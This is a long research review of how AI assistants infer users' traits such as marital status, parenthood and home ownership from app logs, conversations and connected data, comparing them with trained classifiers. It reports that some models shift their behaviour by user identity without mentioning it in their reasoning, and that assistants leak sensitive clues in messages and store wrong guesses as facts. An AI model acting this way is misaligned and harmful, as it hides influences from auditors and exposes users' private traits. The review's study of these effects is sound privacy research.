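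An assistant could treat users of a school's app differently without representing them as parents. Suppose it has learned from its training text that schools and family outings are often mentioned together, so it is more likely to suggest the zoo for Saturday when the school's messages appear in a log. A childless teacher with the same app would also get this suggestion, but parents would get it more often than other people, so comparing the two groups would make it look as if the assistant had inferred who has children.

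One could distinguish between the two explanations by adding an app to the log that suggests the owner is a teacher, such as one for recording pupils' marks. If the assistant stopped suggesting the zoo, it was probably relying on something closer to parenthood than the presence of a school app. If it still suggested the zoo, the school app's name would be the more likely cause.

Whether an assistant infers that a user is a parent or responds directly to an app matters to anyone trying to stop it from treating the user as a parent. Deleting the sentence "this user is a parent" from its notes would have no effect if it responds directly to the app. The distinction matters less to a parent who would have preferred a wine bar to suggestions for small children. Privacy can suffer either way, since somebody who sees a screen full of those suggestions may conclude that the user is a parent even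 if the model did not.

### What models say, and when

A model may respond to a user's traits without mentioning them. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *user awareness in frontier models*. They gave two Claude models the name, email address and profession of one of 280 people, then set tasks unrelated to the user's identity. When the named user was a well-known AI researcher, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. The drop was 5.0 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character.

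Another model reviewed summaries of Claude's reasoning from 14,066 trials and found that only 118 of them, or 0.84%, mentioned the user's identity. In a comparison of 24 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash mentioned the user's identity in 63% of its reasoning, and the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed most of the effect. But Zhong and colleagues supplied the identities, so their experiments show a model using a stated fact without mentioning it. Claude did not have to infer a trait such as marital status from someone's habits.

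In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models attribute traits to people without evidence. They gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" One model answered that the person asking was a white, well-educated, high-income woman living in a city. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 assigned the person asking a gender, race, income level, education level and type of area for nearly every question.

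The researchers prompted the model to make these inferences, though they call them unintended. They told it to look for clues about the person who wrote the question and to "decide on the best options". Each trait had two options, such as high or low income, and no "unknown", so a model that followed the instructions had to choose one. The same models might never have mentioned gender if someone had only asked them about cruises.

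The results show that models differ in how readily they guess when told to. GPT-5 almost always declined, even though the prompt didn't give it that option. Qwen2.5-72B guessed a level of education for more than 95% of the questions but seldom guessed a race or gender. When Panda and colleagues changed the prompt to forbid assumptions based on stereotypes and to require "Unknown" when there were no clear clues, most of the guesses disappeared.

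Most models also guessed white, urban, well-off and highly educated far more often than the alternatives, so they were mainly assuming a default user. A model asked about a sparse usage log might do the same, and a developer who saw only the answer "home owner" could mistake the default for a conclusion from the data.

*DAIQ* also includes a small test of whether a model's guess about the user's gender affects its answers. For three models, the researchers compared the ordinary answer to a question with the answers the model gave when told that the user was a man or a woman. The ordinary answer was slightly closer to the answer for the gender the model had guessed, which the researchers take as evidence that the guess shapes the answer. But the topic of the question could explain both the guess and the answer. A question about mutual funds may lead a model to guess "male" when asked, and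 may also call for a dry, technical answer, without the guess affecting the answer. The differences were also small, between 0.01 and 0.03 on a scale where typical distances were about 0.9.

### From conversations to usage logs

These results all come from invented or real conversations, single questions and account details, not from usage logs or installed-app lists. Some apply to logs better than others.

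Kimi's failure to infer marital status is the finding that applies least to app logs. An argument about a controversial subject may contain no clue to whether someone is married, while a dating app is a good clue. Malmi and Weber's classifier predicted marriage from apps well above chance, so app logs contain information that a language model could use. Kimi also had only one conversation per person, and a month's log contains many more clues. However, a log lacks the writing style that may help a model recognise, for instance, a non-native speaker.

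The influence of topics probably carries over better to app logs. App names are much like topics, so a model that recommends lower salaries after a conversation about job hunting might well do the same after seeing three job-search apps in a log. This is a guess, because the researchers asked the new question straight after a conversation, and an assistant may give less weight to a long table of apps that it opened for some other purpose.

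A simple form of Garg's objection applies to probing a model for parenthood while it reads logs. One would compare the probe with a classifier like Malmi and Weber's, trained on the app names alone. If the probe did no better than the classifier, it might be detecting only the app names preserved in the activations.

One way round this is to test a probe on examples worded differently from those it was trained on, which Garg illustrates with probes for whether a statement is true. Probes trained on statements comparing numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. A classifier trained on the wording of the number statements was 49% accurate on the translations, no better than guessing, so the probes must have picked up something beyond the wording. For logs, one could train a probe on parents who use baby monitors and pregnancy apps, then test it on parents who use only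 school and homework apps, with childless people of similar ages in both the training and test sets. The names of baby apps would be little help on the test set, so a high score there would suggest that the model represents something the two kinds of parent have in common. Showing that the assistant uses it would take a separate experiment.

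## Assistants that keep profiles of their users

Some developers build assistants to infer traits that the user never asked about. These assistants keep a *profile*, a stored set of statements about the user, and add to it while the user reads, writes and chats. Such inferences may surprise the user as much as unprompted ones, even though the assistant was designed to make them.

If such an assistant could read the invented log from the first section, it might go through five steps:

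1. **Observe.** It reads that someone opened a baby monitor app at 06:12.
2. **Write.** It writes the statement "The user has a baby."
3. **Store.** It saves the statement.
4. **Retrieve.** A week later, when the user asks for ideas for Saturday, it looks up what it has saved.
5. **Act.** It suggests the zoo.

Because the third step stores inferences, a wrong one can affect every later answer instead of ending with the conversation, and anyone who gets hold of the profile can read it. Nobody seems to have published a test of these steps on a phone's usage log, so the results below come from screenshots, emails, web searches and conversations.

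### From screenshots to statements

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that carries out all five steps on a computer. When the user types or clicks, the system takes a screenshot, and a model that can read images writes a description of what was on the screen and what the user did. The system can also read notifications. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, does most of the remaining processing.

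The system first judges whether the user would want it to record the observation. It should block a banking password, for example, if nothing in the profile suggests that the user shares such things. It then writes down its reasoning, followed by a statement about the user and a confidence score. In the researchers' example, a wedding invitation appears on the screen. The statement that a friend has invited the user to a wedding gets a confidence of 1.0. The statement that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets only 0.4, because the invitation doesn't show whether the user already owns one.

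The system then compares each new statement with older ones on the same subject and may rewrite them. In one profile, the statement that the user looked at ice cream recipes while writing had a confidence of 6 out of 10. A new statement, also rated 6, was that the user had sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The model merged the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised the confidence to 10.

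This step could go wrong with a usage log. If a nanny opens a baby monitor app every morning for a month, the language model might count each morning as further evidence that she has a baby. All 30 mornings are explained by her job, so together they are hardly better evidence than a few. The model has to estimate on its own how much to discount such overlapping clues.

Old statements become harder to retrieve. The system multiplies a statement's relevance by e^(−2 × d × t), where t is the statement's age in days and d is the model's rating of how quickly it goes out of date. If d is 0.1, a statement keeps 82% of its relevance after one day but only 0.25% after 30. Applied as written, the formula would rank "The user is married" below almost any recent statement unless the system kept rewriting it. Statements whose confidence has fallen to zero stay in the profile, but searches leave them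 out by default.

To show how a product could use the profile, Shaikh and colleagues built an assistant called Gumbo. For each new statement it drafts five suggestions, and it interrupts the user with one if

p × B − (1 − p) × C₁ > −p × C₂

- p is the probability that the user would find the suggestion useful.
- B is the benefit if they do.
- C₁ is the cost of a useless interruption.
- C₂ is the cost of withholding a useful suggestion.

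The language model estimates all four numbers. Rearranging the formula shows that Gumbo interrupts when p is greater than C₁ / (B + C₁ + C₂). Gumbo can therefore act on an inference that has a low confidence score. If B is 6, C₁ is 3 and C₂ is 1, the threshold is 3/10. Gumbo would then suggest a babysitter to someone with a 40% chance of wanting one, even if the doubt was mainly about whether they had children.

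### How often the statements were right

In the first test, 18 people gave the system their last 200 emails. Each then judged ten of the system's statements, and 76% were right. A simpler version, which processed one email at a time and had no stored statements to compare, got 74% right. The difference is well within the margin of error, so storing and revising statements did not clearly make them more accurate.

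Revision with retrieval improved the confidence scores. The researchers measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better, and assigning 50% to every statement scores 0.25. The full system scored 0.17, and a version that revised statements without searching for related ones scored 0.36. But assigning every statement 76%, the full system's average accuracy, would have scored 0.18, so the full system did only slightly better than that. Its confidence scores were most useful at the top of the scale, where every statement with a confidence of 10 was right.

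Many statements were also easy to get right, such as that the person was "annoyed by notifications from Academia.edu". As with Priva-See, the system chose what to make statements about, so the 76% is not comparable with a classifier's accuracy. One of its errors was a fairly confident statement in a participant's profile that was based on a phishing email. Junk mail about mortgages might similarly lead the system to infer that a tenant owns a home.

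In the second test, Gumbo monitored five people's computer screens for five days. All five were acquaintances of the researchers, or acquaintances of acquaintances. Participants rated 79% of the sampled statements as right, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than if every statement had been given 50% confidence. Shaikh and colleagues still call the system calibrated and attribute its errors to underconfidence. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but an application that ignored low-confidence statements would miss many true ones.

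Neither test measured marriage, parenthood or property separately, although Gumbo used information about people's households. It suggested changes to one participant's honeymoon schedule and planned another's house move, taking into account that participant's roommate, budget and worries about moving. Much of this had probably appeared on the participants' screens, so it isn't clear how much Gumbo inferred. The participant who was moving felt uneasy that the system had saved inferences on sensitive topics. The privacy check had allowed these inferences because the participant had looked at the topics and discussed them with other people.

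### An audit of browser assistants

Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, tested whether the ten most popular assistants available as Chrome extensions keep profiles of their users. People use these assistants to search, chat about web pages and summarise them. The researchers posed as a rich man from southern California who was born in the 1980s and liked equestrian sports.

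In one set of trials, the researchers revealed these five traits by typing them into Google searches, or into the assistant's chat if it did not respond to searches. In another, they only browsed, visiting two web pages that hinted at each trait. In a third, they also asked the assistant to summarise the pages. In a control, they revealed nothing. They then asked the assistant five yes-or-no questions, such as "Am I rich?", and repeated them in a new tab. They ran each trial three times and took the majority answer.

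This table shows how many of the five traits each assistant got right. The last column leaves out answers that the assistant also gave in the control:

| Assistant | After searches | After searches, in a new tab | After browsing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Google | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Copilot: AI Assistant | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Monica | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Sider | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Merlin | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Harpa | 5 | 0 | 0 |
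| MaxAI | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Wiseone | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TinaMind | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four assistants therefore kept information about the user beyond the page where they collected it. But this is mostly evidence of memory rather than inference, because the researchers stated nearly everything outright in their searches. To reveal wealth, they wrote that they owned a $100 million mansion, a private jet and a casino. The search that revealed gender also mentioned that the user was about to become a father, but the researchers asked only whether the user was male. They did not test for marriage, parenthood or home ownership.

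Browsing required the assistants to make real inferences, which they did badly, partly because they had little data. Vekaria and colleagues found that none of the ten monitored clicks, scrolling or page visits unless the user was using the assistant. When the researchers asked for summaries of the same pages, Copilot correctly identified the user's location and interest in horses, and still did so in a new tab.

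Even the few correct answers after browsing may be guesses. MaxAI got age and interests right, and Merlin got interests right. But Monica and Sider answered "yes" to both questions in the control, when they had no information about the user. The right answer to every question was "yes", so the test cannot easily show whether an assistant used information about the user or just tends to say "yes". Repeating it with an invented user who had none of the five traits would help distinguish the two.

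Wiseone answered none of the five direct questions correctly after the browsing, but when the researchers asked for holiday ideas in the same tab, it suggested a horse-related activity.

Opening a new tab also tests only whether a profile lasts for a short time. Copilot and Harpa stored the user's whole chat history in the browser, where it can survive closing and reopening, and sent it with each new question. An assistant that does this can infer again from the old messages that the user is rich, even if it never stored that conclusion.

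### Google's Personal Intelligence

Google has built profiling into its assistant, Gemini, through an optional feature called Personal Intelligence. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), a Google vice-president, describes using it to look up the tyre size for the family's minivan. Gemini also suggested different types of tyre and referred to the family's road trips to Oklahoma, which it had found in Google Photos.

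People's emails and photos often contain far too much for Gemini to process at once. According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), the software searches them for what seems relevant to a request and passes only that to the model. The model can therefore infer some things about a user when they ask a question, without a stored statement about them.

Google also describes drawing inferences in its own right. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, as it stood in November 2026, explains that the company uses connected data to create "personal insights" about users, their relationships and the people around them. From photos, depending on the user's settings, it infers interests, places visited and how the user is related to the people pictured. Users can connect:

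- Gmail, Calendar, Drive and other office services
- Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights and Hotels, among others
- contacts, photos and YouTube
- Google Wallet, including information from linked financial accounts

Some of these sources could be better evidence of household traits than an app-usage log. A linked bank account, for example, could show monthly mortgage payments. If the Keep Activity setting is on, Google also trains its models on inferences that helped answer the user's requests.

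Google says Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive data like your health". Gemini will discuss such data if the user asks. Woodward and Venkatachary both give health as the only example, so it is unclear whether this limit covers marital status, children or debt. It can't cover all family relationships, because Google says the feature infers such relationships.

Google also lists known errors but doesn't say how often they occur. Gemini might miss a divorce and suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner, or mistake someone's mother for their grandmother. If someone buys heavy metal concert tickets for a brother, it might conclude that the buyer likes heavy metal. Woodward gives the example of a parent with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might treat the photos as evidence of a love of golf rather than of parenthood, although the parent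 only goes there because of a son.

*Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, October 2026) reported that connected data could also affect advertising. Google's policy is still not to use the content of Gmail, Drive or Photos to personalise adverts by default, but it makes an exception for people who choose to connect that content to a Google service that shows personalised adverts. Someone who connected Gmail to Search to get restaurant tips near their hotel might then see adverts based on their emails. Google says it doesn't give advertisers names or email addresses without permission. Disconnecting Gmail later may not remove information that Search has already saved.

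### Which assistants can read a usage log

None of the assistants in this section is known to read a phone's usage log:

| Assistant | What it can read |
|---|---|
| Gumbo | Screenshots and notifications on a computer |
| The ten browser assistants | Searches, web pages and chats, depending on the assistant |
| Gemini with Personal Intelligence | Emails, calendars, files, photos, searches, videos watched, contacts, payments and location |

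Google's list does not mention records of which apps a person opened, but it does not rule them out, because it gives only examples and also refers to data from the user's Google Account.

Of the data these assistants collect, screen recordings come closest to app-usage logs. Vekaria and colleagues mention two other products, Microsoft's Recall and Screenpipe, that record a computer's screen. Such a recording shows which programs someone opened and for how long, but not what the person did on their phone. One of Gumbo's users regretted that it couldn't see their phone activity.

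A developer could probably connect an app-usage log to the General User Model easily, because the system accepts any text and Android lets an app read the log if the phone's owner gives permission. One of the system's inventors exported step counts and exercise records from a phone and entered them without further preparation. The system generated the statement, with a confidence of 0.6, that the inventor was putting a paper deadline ahead of exercise. The system could process a list of apps and times in the same way, but nobody has measured how accurate its statements would be.

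An assistant that reads only a user's emails can also learn about some of their apps, because many companies send a welcome message when someone opens an account, and app stores send receipts. Like a list of installed apps, these messages don't show whether the user still opens an app.

### Replies that let other people guess

Some assistants write to hotels, colleagues and friends on the user's behalf. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the recipients could work out private facts from such messages. Each invented profile in the test contains 27 ordinary statements about a person and three that point to one sensitive trait, such as diabetes, pregnancy, Judaism or financial distress. The assistant has to answer a routine message, for example about a hotel booking or a company dinner. The 950 cases combine ten people, ten traits and ten messages, excluding pregnant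 men.

A second language model then read only the reply and guessed sensitive traits of its supposed sender. The researchers left out cases where the assistant needed the sensitive information to do its job. They also subtracted the rate at which the model guessed correctly when the profile contained nothing sensitive. The assistant wrote five replies for each case, and the case counted as a leak if any of them was revealing.

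The table shows how often a reply named the trait, and how often the second model's first guess was right. In the two columns on the right, the assistant had an instruction not to overshare sensitive information:

| Assistant's model | Named | Guessed | Named, with instruction | Guessed, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
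| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

With the instruction, most of the models almost never named users' traits, but it was much less effective at stopping them from giving clues. For a pregnant user, an assistant might ask for fully cooked food, drinks without alcohol and a seat near the toilets. For someone with a low income, it might accept a longer journey to save money. These details were meant to help the user, but the tasks did not require them.

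Most of the sensitive statements named the trait, so the main test measured how assistants handle facts they have been given. Huang and colleagues also removed the trait names, leaving, for example, insulin and glucose monitors on a tax record but not the word "diabetes". With the privacy instruction, the guessing rate for GPT-6.1 Sol was 20.6%, almost the same as before. The assistant could pass on clues to a trait not named in its profile. An assistant with a usage log might do the same by asking a hotel for a cot because it had seen a baby monitor app in the log.

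These rates overstate the risk from a single message, since a real assistant sends one reply, not five. The second model also had instructions to look for private traits. A busy hotel clerk would have little reason to do that, though a company that processes thousands of such messages automatically might have more.

### Guesses that enter the record

An assistant's own guesses can become part of its profile of the user. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, studied how this happens in conversations with 300 simulated users. The users' traits came from US census records and included marital status, number of children, vehicles, and whether the household owned or rented its home. A language model played each user through 80 conversations with an assistant, and after each one the assistant's model wrote a summary. The assistant could read its earlier summaries in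 only one of the study's two conditions.

The researchers then had the same model infer 24 traits from all of a user's summaries. After 80 conversations, four models got between 56% and 65% right with memory, and between 50% and 57% without it. This score combines all the traits, so it does not measure how often the models were right about marriage or housing. Both conditions produced the same kind of record, so the difference must come from the conversations' content.

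In 38% of their replies, assistants with memory mentioned or assumed something about the user that they had learned or guessed only from an earlier conversation. Users often confirmed it, sometimes adding details, and the next summary recorded their answers. Users could also leave an assumption uncorrected. The summaries included some of the assistant's assumptions despite instructions to leave them out.

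Suppose an assistant has wrongly guessed from a nanny's usage log that she has a baby. While helping her plan Saturday evening, it asks whether she has found a babysitter. She replies that she is free all evening. Her answer doesn't correct the mistake, and the assistant may take it as confirmation that she has a baby.

Wrong assumptions appeared in only about 3% of replies in the simulations, but they tended to last. Users corrected 31% of them. The summaries recorded 45% as facts about the user, and 33% reappeared the next time the model inferred the user's traits. In another version of the experiment, users tried not to reveal their traits and corrected only 3% of the wrong assumptions, since correcting one usually means revealing the truth.

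Refusing to discuss a trait didn't reliably protect users either. After users without health insurance refused to talk about it, the share of correct inferences rose from 27% to 41%. After insured users refused, the share fell from 90% to 71%. The models apparently treated a refusal as a sign that the user was uninsured. Users chose when to refuse, so other differences between the conversations may explain part of the change.

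Kaneko and colleagues tested whether the assistant's remarks were responsible by removing all mentions of some traits from its replies for ten conversations. Users then revealed fewer of those traits. The reduction was 2.3 times what they had predicted from the effect of each mention on the user's next message alone, which suggests that each mention also led to later ones.

Eight real people also took part in a smaller trial, in which the assistant's memory was switched on or off every five conversations. They were told not to state any of eight traits, including marital status. Across the group, the model inferred 31 traits correctly for the first time while memory was on, and seven while it was off. For seven of the eight people, the model correctly inferred at least one trait they couldn't remember mentioning.

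The simulated users' traits never changed, so the study doesn't show what happens to a stored record of a marriage after a divorce. Developers can weaken the loop with a simple instruction. When the researchers told two of the assistants not to state or assume personal traits unless the user raised them, the share of correct inferences fell from 58% to 53%, the same as without memory. The replies stayed as helpful, though they were slightly less consistent with earlier conversations.

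## Where a language model's inferences differ from a classifier's

An assistant that credits a nanny with a baby does so because it knows what a baby monitor is for. A classifier knows nothing about baby monitors except who used them in its training data, so it makes different mistakes. Take another invented log, covering a month on an American phone:

| App | What it is for | When the owner opened it |
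|---|---|---|
| ClassDojo | messages between teachers and parents | most weekdays, at about 07:40 |
| Zillow | homes for sale and rent | 19 evenings, for about 15 minutes |
| Tinder | dating | every second weekend |
| Two Homes | unknown, released last month | Sundays |

Two Homes is an invented app. The other three are real.

### One log, two methods

Malmi and Weber's logistic regression for marriage gives ClassDojo a weight of 0.40, Zillow 0.55 and Tinder −0.73. The sum, 0.22, gives a 55% probability that the owner is married, again assuming an intercept of zero. Two Homes has no weight because it did not exist when the researchers collected their data. The times don't affect the result either, because the input is only a yes or no for each app. The only possible outputs are "married" and "single", and here the output is "married" by a small margin.

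A language model given the app names and times might instead describe a divorced parent who has the children every second weekend, goes on dates on the other weekends and is looking for somewhere to live. It might also suggest that the user is a teacher, since teachers use ClassDojo too, or enjoys browsing houses they can't afford. Two Homes could support the guess of a divorced parent if it is a calendar for children who alternate between their parents' homes, but if it is for people with a holiday home, the user may be rich. A model whose training text ends before the app's release has to guess the app's purpose from its name, unless it can look the app up.

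These answers are predictions, since nobody seems to have published such a comparison on app logs. Suppose the owner is a married teacher without children who uses Tinder in secret. The classifier's one weak claim happens to be right. The language model's first story is wrong about the children, the divorce and the alternate weekends, because all three depend on the assumption that the owner uses ClassDojo as a parent.

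### How many labelled people a language model can replace

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measured how many labelled examples a classifier needs to match the accuracy of a language model given none. Using records from a long-running American household survey, they described each person to GPT-4 in a paragraph that included age, job, state, marital status and number of children, and asked whether the person owned or rented their home. They then trained classifiers on larger and larger samples of the same records and compared their accuracy with GPT-4's.

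To match GPT-4 at inferring home ownership, one type of classifier needed at least 590 labelled people (the 95% confidence limit), and another needed at least 676. The figures were 41 and 59 for drinking, and 17 and 20 for hourly wages. For smoking, there was no good evidence that GPT-4 did better than a classifier trained on one person.

GPT-4 was wrong about home ownership 24% of the time, even though the survey data it was given included many of the facts that someone would want to infer from an app log. A log might contain much less information. Cai and colleagues' network needed labels for only 200 people to learn from lists of mini-apps, but they did not test a language model on the same lists.

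Labelled examples also help more on some questions than on others. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), a random forest trained on about 960 people predicted political attitudes from other survey answers with 58.3% accuracy. The best language model, with no labelled examples, reached 52.1%, and always guessing the most common answer scored 46.6%. The language models were slightly ahead on average on opinions about how competent the parties are, but 12 points behind on relations between Taiwan and China.

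A model trained on very few labels can be less accurate than a fixed guess. In *Predicting Affective States from Screen Text Sentiment*, Teng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) predicted two students' moods from how positive the text on their phone screens was. They trained a linear regression on nine weeks of each student's data and compared it with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. For one student, the regression's predictions of how "inspired" they felt, on a scale from 1 to 5, were off by 4.78 points on average, while guessing 3 every time would be off by at most 2. Gemini was given no examples and still predicted most feelings better than the regression, but a fixed guess would have done so too.

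### Comparisons on the same records

Language models first came close to the accuracy of trained classifiers when inferring traits from people's writing. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, the latest 200 Facebook status updates from each of 1,000 adults. The models' ratings of each person on five personality dimensions had an average correlation of 0.29 with the person's own questionnaire scores. Peters and Matz call this similar to the accuracy of models trained for the purpose, although the trained model they cite averaged 0.37 on other Facebook users.

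More recent studies have tested both methods on the same people. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age or gender, then had Llama 3.3 70B infer three traits from the rest. They also trained XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, on features computed from the messages. The scores are weighted F1, which counts larger groups more:

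| Trait | Llama 3.3 70B | XGBoost | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age (four groups) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Llama outperforms XGBoost by a large margin on country but only a tiny one on age. Llama's input was the text of the messages, so it could use clues that XGBoost's features may have lost, such as the Portuguese that identified many of the Brazilians. App logs contain no prose, so a language model would probably have less of an advantage with them.

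Records of movement are more like app logs, and on those the two methods performed about equally well. *Where You Go is Who You Are* compares GPT-4o with three trained classifiers on GPS travel diaries recorded by the phones of 617 people. GPT-4o got gender right for 65.3% of people, and the classifiers for between 62.1% and 64.5%. These percentages imply a test group of 124 people, so GPT-4o got one more person right than the best classifier. When sorting people into three age groups, GPT-4o was right 71.0% of the time, while always answering "18 to 44" would have been right 74.2% of the time. The paper's own method, in which GPT-4o first helps to work out what motivates each person's trips, raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 85.5% for gender and 86.3% for age.

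The broadest recent comparison, *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026), uses household surveys, including census records. Its 32 tasks include predicting a family's spending and whether a renter will own a home by the next survey. It compares XGBoost, trained separately for each task, with language models given the same information as text. XGBoost had the best average rank, 3.4, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was close behind at 3.8. On the five housing tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked slightly ahead of XGBoost (5.2 against 5.8), though five tasks are too few to establish a difference. The prompts included each household's recent history, which is far more direct evidence than a list of apps.

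A language model can learn from labels too. *HouseholdBench* trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on about 100,000 labelled examples and averaged 16 of its answers. The model's error on ordinary numerical tasks fell below Fable 5.1's and came close to XGBoost's. A company with labelled users can therefore use both its labels and a language model's general knowledge.

### Correlations and the meanings of names

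Replacing the app names with numbers would not have changed the weights that Malmi and Weber's classifier gave to Walmart and Snapchat. A language model could not make its inferences without the names. Even with them, it would probably underestimate how strongly the Walmart app indicates marriage, because nothing about a supermarket suggests that two thirds of the app's users were married.

A language model can do badly when it has to rely on general knowledge. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) reports that a language model given no examples was 49% accurate on a table of clinical data, no better than guessing, and correctly identified no positive cases. A few examples raised its accuracy to 68.3%. Also telling it which features mattered to a trained XGBoost classifier raised this to 75.3%, compared with 82.3% for XGBoost itself. Apps probably suit language models better than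 clinical measurements do, because many apps have names that describe what they are for.

A language model should have an advantage with new apps. Malmi and Weber's classifier could not have learned anything from the app Two Homes until it had at least ten users and somebody had collected new labels. A language model can interpret a descriptive name on the day of release, but it may misinterpret the name, and nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

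A language model can also give answers that a classifier has no label for. It can infer from the log that the user is a teacher, for example, while a classifier for marriage can only output a marital status. It can also qualify its answer or specify whose child it means. But free-form answers can be wrong in more ways. Some of Priva-See's statements were true of a relative rather than the user, or were no longer true.

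A language model can also decline to answer. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), GPT-4o inferred students' gender and first language from their essays, and could answer "uncertain". It gave a gender for 4–13% of the essays and was right about 86–96% of those. It gave a first language for 97–99%, with an accuracy of 79–86%. Cai and colleagues' network also withheld most of its answers, but they chose the 90% threshold themselves. When a language model simply answers "uncertain", a developer doesn't know what threshold it used.

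### Base rates and calibration

For the log above, the classifier gives a probability of 55%. A language model can also give a probability, but we have less reason to believe that number.

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) compared language models with classifiers on American census records. Each model used ten facts about a person, including age, sex and race, to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers trained two classifiers on 1.5 million people and gave 17 language models no examples. They obtained each language model's score in two ways: by having it choose between answers labelled A and B and taking the probability it assigned to the letter, and by having it write the probability as a number.

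To measure *calibration error*, the researchers sorted people into ten bands by score. In each band they took the gap between the average score and the share of people who really earned more than $50,000, then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bands. If everyone with a score of about 0.8 has only a 60% chance of a high income, that band contributes a gap of 0.2. These are some of the results:

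| Method | AUC | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, trained | 0.90 | 82% | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression, trained | 0.79 | 74% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o mini, choosing a letter | 0.85 | 74% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini, writing a number | 0.83 | 78% | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, choosing a letter | 0.85 | 62% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3 8B, writing a number | 0.81 | 67% | 0.23 |

Llama 3 8B ranked people better than logistic regression did, but its answers were less accurate. When it chose a letter, it was right slightly less often than if it had put everybody at $50,000 or below. That would have been right 63% of the time, since a model that put everybody above $50,000 was right 37% of the time. Llama's scores were therefore a fairly good guide to who was likelier to have a high income, but a poor guide to how likely anyone was to have one.

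Asking for a number reduced the calibration error of most models trained to follow instructions, as the models in assistants are, but it made the ranking slightly worse on most tasks. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) reports the same trade-off for newer models that sort texts into categories. The better method therefore depends on whether someone needs a good ranking or believable probabilities.

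#### Where the probabilities go wrong

Language models often seem to err because they misestimate how common a trait is. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on 31 data sets, including social surveys and medical records. They found that a model's scores were often too high or too low for almost everyone, even when it ranked people well. Such a model can pick out the facts that point to a trait but misestimates how many people have it. With a classifier, someone can at least look up the base rate in the training data and adjust for a new group.

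In *Leveraging LLMs to Predict Affective States via Smartphone Sensor Features*, Gemini rated the feelings of ten students from a week of data that included app use. Without examples, its ratings of how "afraid" they felt were off by 2.51 points on a five-point scale, the worst result for any feeling. One example of a week with known ratings reduced its error by 43.5% on average for negative feelings, but by only 10% for positive ones. A single example can show that a student's rating for fear may be very low in an ordinary week, but not much about how phone use relates to fear.

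GPT-3.5 had the same weakness in a 2024 test, also dated now, on essays from 300 dating profiles. The test compared its probabilities with a baseline that gave every writer the same probabilities, based on how common each trait was in the population. On the Brier scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on gender (0.27 against 0.50) but not on sexuality (0.42 against 0.29) or age (0.53 against 0.50). It got the age group right for 66% of writers, compared with the baseline's 53%, so its poor score for age must come from too much confidence in its wrong answers. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards lowered the score for age to 0.31 and for sexuality to 0.18, but rescaling requires data on people whose traits are known.

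When language models have to give an answer without a probability, they can choose the most common one too often. Kimi did this with "never married" in Neplenbroek and colleagues' study, and much newer models did it in *HouseholdBench*. One *HouseholdBench* task was to predict whether unemployed people would still be unemployed a month later. Three leading models predicted that 94–100% of them would be, but only half were. On five of the nine categorical tasks, GPT-6 Astra gave the most common answer for every person. This can be a sensible way to maximise accuracy when the evidence is weak, but it can't identify which people are the exceptions.

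#### Why one good result says little about the next

Ren and colleagues' results suggest that checking whether a model can infer gender from a set of logs doesn't show whether it can infer marital status or property ownership from them. They had GPT-4o mini predict different columns of the same tables. In many tables, it predicted one column with an AUC above 0.9 and another with an AUC below 0.5. Differences between data sets accounted for only 19% of the variation in AUC, and the rest was between questions about the same data.

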